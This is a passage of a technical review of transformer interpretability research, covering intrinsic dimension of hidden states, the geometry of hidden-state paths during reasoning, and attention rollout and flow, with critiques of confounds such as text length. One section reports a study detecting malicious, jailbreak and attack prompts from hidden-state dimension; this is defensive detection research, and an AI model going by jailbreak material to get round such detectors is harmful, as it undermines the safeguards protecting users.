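The true dimension of hidden states is unknown, so analysts look for a range of scales over which the estimate is roughly constant. This can mislead, because the estimate for the spiral also barely changes between the first two rows. Very wide neighbourhoods cause errors too, because the surface curves within them. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimator that adapts the scale to the data.

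The choice of tokens matters at least as much. Some studies take the last token of each of many texts, some average the tokens of each text into one vector, and some take all the tokens of a single text. These methods produce different point clouds, and the same change in the text can raise the dimension of one and lower that of another.

### The peak in the middle layers

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers trained on protein sequences (35 million to 3 billion parameters) and on images (76 million to 1.4 billion). It averaged the hidden states over each sequence and estimated their intrinsic dimension with TwoNN. The dimension peaked in roughly the first third of the layers and then fell. In the protein models, it peaked at about 20 to 32 and settled between 5 and 7.

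The layers after the peak were best at grouping related items. In the larger protein models, about 80 per cent of a protein's nearest neighbours in these layers were distant evolutionary relatives, compared with about 40 per cent at the last hidden layer. In the image models, neighbours were most likely to show the same kind of object about 40 per cent of the way through the layers, where the two larger models had a minimum in dimension. In a preliminary test, Llama 2 70B had three peaks in dimension, and neighbours most often had the same sentiment at the first minimum.

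Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, which all have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 coordinates. They took 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three collections of text, recorded the last token's state and applied GRIDE, usually with k near 32. Halving or doubling k changed the estimates very little. The estimated dimension was in the tens throughout, with a broad peak from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 in four of the models and from about layer 17 to 23 in OPT.

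Several tests link the peak to language processing:

- When the researchers shuffled the words, dimension stayed low at every layer.
- In Pythia, the peak was absent early in training and grew as training went on.
- Probes for surface features, such as a sentence's length, became less accurate through the peak.
- Probes that had to notice two swapped words, two clauses in the wrong order or an out-of-place word reached their best accuracy, or close to it, within the peak.
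- Simple classifiers of film reviews and toxic comments also reached their full accuracy there.

Most of these results could reflect depth rather than dimension, since any change about a third of the way through the layers will coincide with the peak in dimension. OPT is the most informative case because its peak comes much later. Its probes also reached full accuracy later, and it kept information about sentence length for longer. However, this is only one model, and the researchers did not change any layer's dimension to see whether the probes or the model's predictions got worse.

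Cheng and colleagues place the most abstract processing at the peak in intrinsic dimension, whereas Valeriani and colleagues place it at the minimum that follows. Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues used only the last token's state and tested for meaning with trained probes, while Valeriani and colleagues averaged the states of all the tokens and compared nearest neighbours. A trained probe can find a feature that accounts for little of the variance, but nearest neighbours share a feature only if it has a large effect on distance. A feature could therefore become readable at the peak and dominate distances only after other variation has shrunk. This would fit the finding that the probes for syntax and meaning stayed accurate after the peak.

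### Better models and earlier peaks

Cheng and colleagues also found that models with an earlier peak predicted text better. The Spearman correlation between the start of the peak and average surprisal was 0.65 (p = 0.01). Models with higher peaks also tended to have lower surprisal, but this correlation was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09).

The 15 data points behind these correlations come from five models, each tested on three collections of text. Each model's peak started at nearly the same layer on all three, so the data on timing are closer to five independent observations than 15. With five observations, only a perfect ordering would be statistically significant. OPT is also the oldest of the five models and has by far the latest peak, so it may account for much of the correlation. As with effective rank, differences in training could affect both the geometry and the loss.

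Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that the early phase of processing takes up fewer layers as training continues. This fits the idea that better models finish this phase sooner, though longer training could both improve the model and shorten the phase. They also found that layers with higher intrinsic dimension better predicted people's brain responses to language, but this is not evidence about the model's own behaviour.

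### Dimension and surprisal within a prompt

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) estimated a separate dimension for each prompt from the hidden states of all its tokens. They used the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 texts and tested the five models above except OLMo. In all four, prompts with higher average surprisal tended to have a higher dimension, and the correlation was already present in the early layers. In OPT-6.7B, the Spearman correlation was 0.69 using TwoNN and 0.73 using GRIDE on the fourth and eighth neighbours.

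Their explanation starts at the output. The unembedding is linear, so the final hidden states and the logits have nearly the same dimension. If the logits can vary in more ways, the argument goes, the predictions will on average be spread over more tokens. In a toy case where every distribution over D tokens is equally likely, the average entropy is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D ≈ ln D − 0.42 (for large D)

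Doubling every logit makes a model's predictions more confident but doesn't change the logits' estimated dimension, because the estimate depends only on the ratios of distances between logit vectors, and all those distances double. In Llama, the correlation between the logarithm of the logits' dimension and average entropy was 0.6, which leaves almost two thirds of the variation unexplained.

Shuffling the tokens within a prompt raised the intrinsic dimension of their hidden states, and cutting the text into smaller pieces before shuffling raised it further. Replacing as few as 10 per cent of the words with random ones also raised it. Cheng and colleagues, however, compared the last tokens of many texts and found that shuffling lowered the dimension. The tokens of one coherent text share a subject, so their states are related, and shuffling weakens those relations. Across many texts, coherent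 context probably lets the last tokens' states differ in more ways, and shuffling removes that context. A high dimension can therefore accompany either poor or good predictions, depending on whether the tokens come from one text or are the last tokens of many.

The choice of estimator also affects the results. Viswanathan and colleagues cite earlier work on OPT-6.7B that correlated the peak intrinsic dimension of whole datasets with surprisal. The correlation was 0.51 with one estimator and a non-significant 0.13 with TwoNN.

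### Whether dimension adds to surprisal

Surprisal is already available when a model processes a prompt, whereas intrinsic dimension requires finding each token's neighbours at every layer. To be useful as a measure of uncertainty, intrinsic dimension would have to predict something that surprisal does not. Viswanathan and colleagues did not hold surprisal fixed to test whether it does.

Their closest comparison is a test for malicious prompts. They trained one classifier on the dimension at each layer of Llama 3 8B and another on the entropy at each layer. To get the entropy, they used a trained readout that turns middle-layer states into next-token predictions. These are the accuracies on prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens:

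| Dataset | Dimension | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94% | 96% |
| Jailbreak | 92% | 65% |
| Attack | 90% | 98% |

Intrinsic dimension was much more accurate than entropy on one dataset and somewhat less accurate on the other two. On prompts of 100 to 500 tokens, entropy was more accurate in every comparison, at 88 to 98 per cent against 59 to 91 per cent for dimension. Estimates of dimension are noisier when there are fewer tokens, which limits the measure's use for ordinary short requests.

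The researchers did not report a classifier that combined the two measures, so it is unclear how much dimension would add. They also did not include a classifier trained on the wording of the prompts. In the attack dataset, the harmless examples came from a general collection of text and the attacks from elsewhere, so wording alone might separate them. The labels describe the prompt, not whether the model would have complied.

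Dimension may be more useful for locating where in a model a difference arises. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares simpler and more complex English sentences in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One comparison changes only "and" to "that", which turns a list of clauses into nested clauses. Because the other words are the same, the difference in dimension can't come from a more varied vocabulary.

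| More complex sentences | Where their dimension was higher |
|---|---|
| Nested clauses instead of a list | Usually from around the peak onwards |
| A clause between subject and verb ("The potters that the politicians advised were waiting") | Mostly before the peak |
| Ambiguous about which noun a clause describes | Slightly higher at most layers |

Average surprisal was also higher for the complex sentences in every model and comparison, so it was enough to tell which sentences were harder. But a single surprisal value can't show that nesting and long-distance agreement affect different layers.

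Baroni and colleagues then removed one layer at a time and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. Removing a layer usually changed more predictions for nested clauses than for lists. In four of the six models, the effect on nested clauses was especially strong around the peak. The other two comparisons showed no such difference between simple and complex sentences. The nested-clause results are evidence that the layers near the peak matter for nesting, but removing a layer deletes everything it computes, so the experiment does not test the effect of dimension itself.

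### Dimension and correct answers

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) looked for a link between intrinsic dimension and accuracy in 28 open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last token's states, which was usually between 5 and 37 in models with hidden states of 768 to 4,096 coordinates. To find the layer at which an answer emerges, they applied the unembedding matrix to each layer's state and checked whether the correct option ranked highest.

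The dimension of the feed-forward outputs typically rose and then fell, but only where a model did clearly better than the baseline. On science and mathematics questions, accuracy always rose most sharply after the dimension peaked. The researchers call this evidence correlational. An event that always happens in the middle layers will precede one that always happens later, much as the early collapse in Billa's models preceded every skill learned late. The unembedding matrix is also designed for the final layer, so a middle layer may contain the answer in a form that the matrix can't decode.

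In the LLaMA family, a lower intrinsic dimension at the last layer tended to accompany higher accuracy, but the strength of the relation varied so much between datasets that the researchers call it a "very weak" proxy for generalisation. The correlation disappeared when they included only models that beat the baseline. Last-layer dimension may therefore help identify which models can do a task, but it doesn't show which of those models is better.

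Adding worked examples to the prompt also lowered the last-layer dimension and usually raised accuracy. But examples show the model what form the answer should take, which could make its final states more alike even when the answers are wrong.

### The whole cloud and the directions that separate answers

The intrinsic dimension of a set of hidden states can be unrelated to whether correct and incorrect answers can be told apart from those states. Suppose the states for correct answers fill a ten-dimensional region, and those for incorrect answers fill an identical region shifted sideways, so that a single direction separates the two groups. Moving the groups further apart makes them easier to separate, but each group's dimension stays at 10 because the distances within it don't change.

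*The Confidence Manifold* measured the intrinsic dimension of hidden states and the number of directions that best separate correct from incorrect answers. The researchers gave eleven models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions. The hidden states had a dimension of 20 to 55 in early layers and about 8 to 12 at the layer where a probe worked best. The researchers then used the correct and incorrect labels to choose a few directions, and trained probes on those alone. These probes were most accurate with 2 to 8 directions. In GPT-2, AUROC fell from 0.76 with 3 directions to 0.62 with 32, but in Qwen2.5-14B only from 0.95 to 0.94.

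The number of useful directions depends partly on the amount of labelled data, because a probe that uses more directions needs more examples to avoid fitting noise. A separate test in five of the models swapped parts of the hidden states between correct and incorrect answers to flip the predicted correctness. The swaps worked best when they covered 1 to 5 dimensions.

Comparing a hidden state's distances to the average state for correct answers and the average state for incorrect ones detected wrong answers about as well as a trained probe. The two groups therefore differ mainly in position, like the shifted regions above, and intrinsic dimension does not measure position. This may be why a label-free estimate of local dimension detected wrong answers barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58. Lower dimension was associated with better probe performance, but it explained only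 18 per cent of the variation in that performance.

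## The shape of hidden-state paths across text and reasoning

Shuffling the hidden states from a text would not change the estimate of their intrinsic dimension. Measures of a path depend on the order of the states, so they could show how a model's state develops as it reads a sentence or works through a problem. Several of these measures also depend on the number of steps in the path, which makes their effects easy to confuse with those of text length.

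### Path length, displacement, directness and curvature

Path length is the sum of the distances between consecutive hidden states, and displacement is the straight-line distance from the first state to the last. For a path of T steps from h₀ to h_T,

path length = Σ |hₜ − hₜ₋₁|

displacement = |h_T − h₀|

directness = displacement / path length

Directness is 1 for a straight line and 0 for a path that returns to its starting point. A path from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 4) has a length of 7, a displacement of 5 and a directness of 5/7, or about 0.71.

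Curvature has several definitions. King and colleagues use the angle between consecutive steps, which is 90 degrees in this example. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* uses Menger curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three consecutive states. The radius here is 2.5, so the curvature is 0.4. Menger curvature depends on step size as well as how sharply the path turns, so doubling every coordinate would halve it to 0.2 but leave the angle at 90 degrees. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, call the cosine of the angle "temporal curvature". The cosine is highest when the path is straight, so "high curvature" can mean opposite things in different papers.

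A path across layers has the same number of steps for every token, while a path across tokens gets longer as the text does. Some studies record only every tenth token, or one state per turn of a conversation, which changes both the number of steps and their size.

### Why longer paths look less direct

Suppose a path takes T steps of length 1, each in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared displacement is about T. The path length is exactly T, which gives

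directness ≈ √T / T = 1/√T

The directness of a random walk falls as 1/√T, from about 0.1 after 100 steps to 0.05 after 400, even though the walk follows the same rule throughout. Models tend to write longer responses to harder problems and to get more of those problems wrong, so directness would correlate with both difficulty and errors even if every path were a random walk. Some studies divide displacement by the number of tokens, but this doesn't remove the effect of length, because the result also falls as 1/√T.

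Directness can fall faster than this. If the states were independent draws from the same distribution, the first and last would be about as far apart as any two consecutive states, and directness would be about 1/T, or 0.01 after 100 steps. A correction for length therefore has to estimate from the data how directness falls with length.

The average angle between steps doesn't have this problem. It is about 90 degrees for the random walk and 120 degrees for independent draws, however long the path is.

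### Curvature and uncertainty about the next token

King and colleagues reasoned that a straight path makes the next state easy to extrapolate, so next-token entropy should be lower when the recent path is straight. In GPT-2 XL, average curvature fell from the early layers to a minimum around layer 23 of 48. The correlation between recent curvature and next-token entropy rose over the same layers and peaked at about 0.15 near that minimum. Pythia-2.8B showed the same pattern. Text length can't explain the correlation mechanically, because the measure always averages three angles.

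The researchers also tested the average size of the recent hidden states and the average distance between them. Both were related to entropy more weakly than curvature was, or only in later layers, so curvature in the middle layers is not just a stand-in for long vectors or large steps. A further control would be the surprisal of the recent tokens, because an unexpected word might both bend the path and raise the entropy of the next-token prediction.

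When King and colleagues nudged single hidden states in the middle layers, entropy rose and fell with curvature only if the nudge lay along the path's recent directions. In the early layers, the nudges had almost no effect on entropy. In the late layers of Pythia-2.8B, nudges that increased curvature tended to lower entropy. These late nudges also disrupted the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the researchers don't interpret the reversal as a meaningful effect of geometry. Still, increasing curvature does not make the model less certain at every depth.

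They then trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on 100 million tokens, changing curvature by adding a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded large angles at layers 7 and 8. (Adding the term at other layers made the models worse at predicting text.) They trained each version three times with different random seeds. The straightened models had lower entropy than ordinary ones on all three test datasets, and the more bent models had higher entropy on two of the three. The differences were small, and the loss on held-out text was similar in all versions.

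This experiment is causal evidence about the effects of the training penalty, since the researchers controlled which models received it. It is weaker evidence about the effects of curvature, because penalizing angles can change the hidden states in many other ways. King and colleagues also measured entropy only on sentences where curvature had fallen in the straightened models and risen in the bent ones. If curvature and entropy vary together for some other reason, choosing sentences by curvature could create part of the entropy difference. Lower entropy also isn't necessarily an improvement, since the straightened models were more confident but no better at predicting text. The study did not test whether their confidence was better calibrated.

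### Harder problems and the length correction

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* studied much longer paths, from models solving 500 problems each in competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once). It compared six reasoning models, trained to write out long solutions before answering, with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same family and size. The models have 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two of the reasoning models share a baseline.

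The researchers first estimated each problem's difficulty from the results of 32 models, using the formula

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. The researchers then recorded the hidden state at every tenth token of the reasoning and at five layers, over five attempts per problem.

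Before any correction, harder problems had less direct paths. In programming, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73 for the reasoning models. To remove the effect of length, the researchers fitted a line for each model and layer that predicted directness from the logarithm of the number of tokens, and kept only what the line did not explain. The median correlations between difficulty and this remainder were:

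| Problems | Reasoning models | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

After the correction, the reasoning models' paths were more direct on harder problems than their length would suggest, and this was clear in programming and satisfiability. However, the reasoning models differed much from the baselines only in programming. In satisfiability, the baselines showed the same relation, so reasoning training is not needed to produce it.

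The programming result appeared at all five layers and within the first 10 per cent of the reasoning. It also held among correct answers alone (+0.40), but was much weaker among incorrect ones (+0.10).

The main weakness is that the result depends on how the analysis corrects for length. Replacing the logarithm of length with 1/√length, the form a random walk suggests, gave nearly the same results (rank correlation of 0.96 with the original ones). Fitting the logarithm of directness gave results unrelated to the original ones (−0.003), and comparing only responses of similar length gave results negatively correlated with them (−0.62). The gap between reasoning models and baselines in programming remained under all four corrections, but its size varied.

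The study's other main measure, how much Menger curvature varies along the path, was more consistent across corrections for length. In programming, this variation was lower on harder problems, with a median correlation of about −0.5 in the reasoning models. But the correlation shrank to −0.02 when the researchers compared responses of similar length, which is the most direct control because it doesn't assume any formula for the effect of length. The need to correct for length is therefore clear, but the size of the relation in programming is uncertain.

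The visible text may also carry much of the same information. Three small language models labelled each sentence of the programming solutions, for example as a place where the solver changed its approach or expressed doubt. In the four reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, each of these two behaviours statistically accounted for at least 71 per cent of the relation between difficulty and corrected directness. They accounted for much less in the other two models. Counting these behaviours requires only the text, so the counts would be a useful baseline for the geometric measure.

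The researchers looked for a cause inside the 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A probe could predict difficulty from the model's hidden states, so they removed the directions that carried this information until the probe no longer could. The corrected correlation stayed at 0.483. Pushing the states along the probe's direction during reasoning had no more effect than pushing them in a random direction. The part of the hidden state that linearly encodes difficulty therefore doesn't seem to shape the path, and it isn't known what does.

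### Predicting whether an answer is correct

A path that tracks difficulty may not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, tried to predict correctness from the first fifth of a response. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, used displacement and curvature over the whole response. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, studied a model that reasons in vectors instead of words. Liang and colleagues studied agents that hold long conversations and use tools. The studies controlled different things, and their predictors use different amounts of the hidden state.

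| Study | Length | Question difficulty | Token probability | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masoomi and colleagues | Fixed in one test | Not controlled | Compared, not combined | Classifier, mostly on coordinates of the states |
| Jiang and colleagues | Grouped by number of reasoning steps | Same grouping only | Compared, not combined | Two geometric summaries, along directions chosen with labels |
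| Wang and colleagues | Same for every path | Not controlled | Tested separately | Geometric summaries |
| Liang and colleagues | Partly, by aligning turns | Not controlled | Not compared | Geometric summaries |

Masoomi and colleagues gave 86 mathematics problems to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and collected three responses per problem. They describe the choice of layer and classifier as preregistered but cite no public registration. On problems not used for training, the classifier reached AUROCs of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 for the three models, using the first fifth of each response.

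A fifth of a long response contains more tokens than a fifth of a short one, so the result of this test could still depend on response length. The researchers therefore repeated it with only the first 64 tokens of each response. The AUROCs were 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84, so differences in length can't explain the result.

More seriously, the classifier may be detecting question difficulty. Half of the questions came from the easiest of five levels and half from the hardest. The 0.5-billion-parameter model, for instance, got 64 per cent of its responses right on the easy questions and 12 per cent on the hard ones. Predicting that every easy question will be answered correctly and every hard one incorrectly would give an AUROC of about 0.78, 0.84 and 0.80 in the three models. The classifier beats this in the smallest and largest models but not in the middle one. It would have to separate right from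 wrong responses to questions of the same level to show that it detects something about the reasoning.

The classifier also measures shape only loosely. Of its 77 inputs, 75 are the positions, spread and average velocity of the states along 15 principal components. Only two, the average step size and its variation, describe the path regardless of where it lies. The inputs include the first state of the response, which can carry information about the question before any reasoning. The method is therefore closer to a probe than to a test of directness or curvature.

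Masoomi and colleagues compared the classifier with scores based on the model's output probabilities. Using the first fifth of a response from the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier reached 0.90 under a slightly different test, while the best probability-based score reached 0.73. However, a single hidden-state score from an earlier method, LLM-Check, reached 0.89. The classifier's advantage over that score was clearer on complete responses (0.91 against 0.83).

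In the same study, a count of principal components separated hard problems from easy ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. In the largest model, explaining 95 per cent of the variance in a response's hidden states took an average of 285 components for hard problems and 155 for easy ones. But longer responses can need more components because they contain more states. The researchers excluded responses that hit the length limit but did not adjust for the length of the others. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* tested a similar count on programming problems. After adjustment for length, the count's median correlation with difficulty fell from +0.65 to +0.18 in the reasoning models and from +0.24 to −0.03 in the baselines.

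### Displacement and curvature as signs of good reasoning

Jiang and colleagues come closer to testing the shape of the path. They used four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and six sets of questions, ranging from school mathematics to the morals of fables. For each response, they computed the displacement per token and an average curvature at the last layer. Correct responses tended to have higher displacement and lower curvature. A simple classifier using only these two numbers reached an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.87, depending on the model and the questions.

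Displacement and curvature overlap because both depend on step size. Like Menger curvature, this version of curvature doubles when all the steps shrink by half. A path with the same shape but smaller steps therefore has lower displacement and higher curvature, which is the pattern of the incorrect responses. Step size can't explain everything, since using both measures worked better than using either alone. On school mathematics problems in one model, the AUROC was 0.81 with both, 0.76 with displacement only and 0.72 with curvature only.

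The result also depends on labelled examples. The researchers used them to choose eight directions along which correct responses moved more, relative to incorrect ones, and then measured the paths only along those directions. They tested on new questions, so the choice did not simply fit the test data. Without this selection, the area under the precision–recall curve, another score for detectors, fell only from 0.83 to 0.81 on the school problems.

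The classifier usually beat the model's token probabilities by a wide margin, but its advantage over ordinary probes was often small. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the classifier scored 0.749 on competition mathematics and a probe scored 0.747. The study did not test whether adding the two path measures to a probe or to token probabilities improves either.

Length matters here because displacement per token falls with length in a random walk. Jiang and colleagues found that total displacement grew with length T roughly as T^0.82 in correct responses and T^0.53 in incorrect ones. The exponent for incorrect responses is close to the 0.5 expected of a random walk, so they gained less displacement from each extra token. When the researchers grouped responses by the number of reasoning steps, the AUROC in the same 8-billion-parameter model was between 0.75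 and 0.78 in every group. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although responses within a group can still differ in length and difficulty.

Displacement can be low even when the answer is right. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, studied 4,780 solutions that reached the right answer but often went on reasoning afterwards. Another model marked the sentences at the end that could be removed without losing the reasoning behind the answer. Displacement per token was 1.65 in the marked sentences and 2.83 in the rest, and 79 per cent of the solutions had lower displacement in the marked sentences. Curvature differed much less (1.09 against 1.17).

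Displacement may reflect whether a model is still working something out rather than whether it is right. Position could also explain the difference, because the marked sentences always come last and hidden states might move less towards the end of any long text. The two groups of sentences also overlapped so much in displacement that He and colleagues advise against using it to choose individual sentences to delete. Removing the marked endings from training data improved the models trained on it, but this shows the effect of removing text rather than of changing a path.

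### Two negative or weak results

Wang and colleagues found no useful difference in shape between correct and incorrect reasoning paths. They used a GPT-2 model trained with COCONUT, a method that feeds the hidden state back into the model as its next input instead of turning it into a word. The model produces six of these hidden states for each problem and then writes its answer. The researchers randomly switched off some of the network's units during reasoning to get different paths for the same problem.

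On school mathematics problems, directness averaged 0.22 for correct paths and 0.21 for incorrect ones, and the angles between steps totalled 9.32 radians for correct paths and 9.38 for incorrect ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Correct paths were slightly more spread out. Every path has five steps, so length can't have hidden or created a difference.

These paths also differ from those of written reasoning. A five-step random walk would have a directness of about 0.45, and independent draws about 0.2. The average angle between steps was about 134 degrees, so the path repeatedly doubled back. This is probably because COCONUT uses two vectors per reasoning step, and the researchers found that the first and second vectors form separate clusters. The path jumps between the clusters whether or not the answer is right, which could hide any smaller difference in shape.

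A classifier with access to the full vectors did better than the shape measures, correctly classifying 76 per cent of the correct answers and 73 per cent of the incorrect ones. But when Wang and colleagues used it to choose among 16 attempts at the same problem, accuracy rose only from 31.1 to 32.4 per cent, although 42.6 per cent of problems had at least one correct attempt. Choosing by the probability of the answer did no better, at 31.4 per cent. The classifier's gain may have been small because it detected easy problems more than good reasoning, and difficulty is the same for every attempt at one problem.

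Paths across layers have also given mixed results. Chain-of-Embedding, an earlier method that needs no labels, measures how far and how sharply hidden states move from layer to layer. When Masoomi and colleagues tested it on complete responses, its better version reached an AUROC of about 0.75 in models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, its AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.75, sometimes worse than guessing.

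### Using the path to guide a model

Liang and colleagues tested whether path measures are useful while a model is still working. Their agents used Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters to handle simulated customer requests for a shop and an airline in the τ-Bench benchmark. The researchers recorded one hidden state per turn, at the end of the incoming message. The cosine between consecutive steps averaged 0.03 to 0.09 lower in failed conversations, so the path reversed direction more sharply.

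Failed conversations also lasted longer. Recording one state per turn stops long messages from adding steps, but conversations with more turns still have more steps. If the cosine changes over a conversation, its average over all turns will still depend on the conversation's length.

The researchers then used the measure as a trigger for extended reasoning. Qwen3 models can reason at length before replying or answer at once, and the agent switched to reasoning whenever the cosine fell below a threshold. A second trigger used the rate at which the states spread out over the conversation. The success rate rose from 24.1 per cent without extended reasoning to 39.6 per cent with the geometric triggers, while token use fell by 11.2 per cent because fewer conversations reached the turn limit.

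Most of this gain does not depend on geometry, as the averages over the two tasks and two models show:

| When the agent reasons at length | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% |
| First two turns only | about 35% |
| Every turn | about 35% |
| First two turns, then when the cosine is low | 39.4% |

The reported 39.6 per cent comes from using the better of the two geometric triggers in each setting. The cosine trigger alone does almost as well, but it beats reasoning on just the first two turns by about 4.5 percentage points, not 15. The researchers varied the cosine threshold between settings, from −0.20 to −0.10, and apparently chose it on the same tasks, which could exaggerate the gain.

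Simpler triggers may work nearly as well as the cosine trigger. On the shop tasks with the smaller model, reasoning whenever the agent was about to look something up gave 39.3 per cent, compared with 39.7 per cent for the cosine trigger. The best action to trigger on differed between the shop and airline tasks, so the cosine trigger could still be more convenient. Triggering equally often on random turns would show whether the timing matters, and triggering on high next-token entropy would show whether hidden states are needed.

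Jiang and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning, and added a small reward for hidden-state paths with high displacement per token and low curvature to the usual reward for correct answers. Compared with the same training without the extra reward, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 39.7 to 44.0 per cent in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 67.8 to 71.2 per cent in one with 1.5 billion. This is some evidence that rewarding the shape of a path can change behaviour. But displacement per token is usually higher in shorter responses, so the reward may have worked partly by discouraging long ones. Training another copy with a reward for brevity instead would test this.

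## Attention rollout and attention flow

Attention rollout and attention flow use a transformer's attention matrices, rather than its hidden states, to estimate how much each input token contributes to a token's state in a later layer. Abnar and Zuidema proposed both methods in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) because a late layer's attention matrix is hard to interpret by itself. In a late layer, the state at the position of "cat" also contains information from other words, so attention to that position draws on those words too.

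### The rollout algorithm

1. At each layer, average the attention matrices of all the heads. Call the result A.
2. Mix it half and half with the identity matrix I, to get M = ½A + ½I. The identity stands for the residual connection, through which each token's old state carries over to the next layer.
3. Multiply the mixed matrices, with the latest layer on the left:

rollout = M_L … M₂M₁

Each row of the resulting matrix sums to one and gives the estimated share of each input token in one final state. The matrix multiplication computes each share by adding up the weights of all paths from the token to that state, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

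A decoder is a model whose tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. In a decoder with two layers and two tokens, the first token can attend only to itself, so its row in each layer's attention matrix is always (1, 0).

| Layer | Second token's attention | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) |

At layer 2, the second token takes 0.4 from the first token's state, which comes entirely from the first token. It takes 0.6 from its own state, which comes 0.2 from the first token and 0.8 from the second. The rollout for the second token is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 from the first token and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from the second.

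### The pull towards early tokens

In this example, weight that reaches the first token never leaves it. If the second token has a mixed self-weight of 0.6 at each of ten layers, its share falls to 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent, and the first token gets the other 99.4 per cent. In a longer text, weight can stop at the tokens in between, but it only moves towards the beginning. Attention sinks at the first token speed up this movement.

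Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on encoders, whose tokens can attend in both directions. They warned that the methods would favour early tokens in a decoder, and advised correcting first for how many tokens each position can see. One simple check is to compute the rollout for a model that attends equally to every visible token. In the two-token example this gives (0.44, 0.56), so the first token's share of 0.52 is higher than position alone would produce.

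*Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) uses the Dobrushin coefficient to describe a related problem in encoders. The distance between two rows of the rollout matrix is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, and the coefficient is the largest distance between any two rows. It is 0 if all the rows are the same and 1 if some pair has no overlap. For the rows (1, 0) and (0.52, 0.48), it is 0.48.

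They trained small transformers, with hidden states of 64 numbers, to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements. Each measurement was a token. They averaged the rollout matrices over the test data:

| Layers | Dobrushin coefficient | R² of age predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.69 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.69 |

With 11 layers, the rows are almost identical, so the averaged rollout can no longer show which measurements contributed to which final state. The coefficient roughly halves with each added layer. Half-and-half mixing would produce this rate by itself if all tokens attended in the same way, because the rows would then differ only through the identity matrix, whose weight halves with each layer. The decline may therefore reflect the mixing rule more than anything the models learned. Biccari and colleagues did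 not compare it with the decline in untrained models.

The rows all approach a common row, which Biccari and colleagues call the propagation profile. This profile does depend on training. It was nearly uniform in untrained models and clearly less so in trained ones. To see whether it identified the measurements that mattered, they compared it with a gradient-based method, which estimates importance from how the prediction responds to changes in the input. On average, the two methods shared 50 to 78 per cent of their top six measurements, depending on depth, but their rankings of all 72 were almost uncorrelated. They therefore treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not as an explanation of the prediction.

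### Attention flow

Attention flow treats each mixed attention weight as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the most that can flow between it and the later state. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe also share its capacity.

In the two-token example, the second token's final state can receive 0.4 from the first input through the first token's state, and another 0.2 through its own earlier state, where the layer 1 connection has a capacity of 0.2. The first input therefore scores 0.6. The second input also scores 0.6, because its only path has capacities of 0.8 and 0.6 and the smaller one limits the flow. The scores don't have to add up to one, since each comes from a separate maximum-flow problem.

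Flow requires much more computation than rollout. For a model with d layers and a text of n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema report that computation grows in proportion to d·n² for rollout and d²·n⁴ for flow. Doubling the length of the text therefore multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

Solving for all the input tokens at once creates another difficulty. The largest total flow is unique, but the way it divides among the tokens is not. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) show in *Generalized Attention Flow* that this is common in practice. In the example, the total is 1, and any division from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.4) achieves it. The algorithm's arbitrary choice among these divisions can therefore determine which token ranks first. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a term that penalises flows close to the limits of the pipes, which leaves only one best solution.

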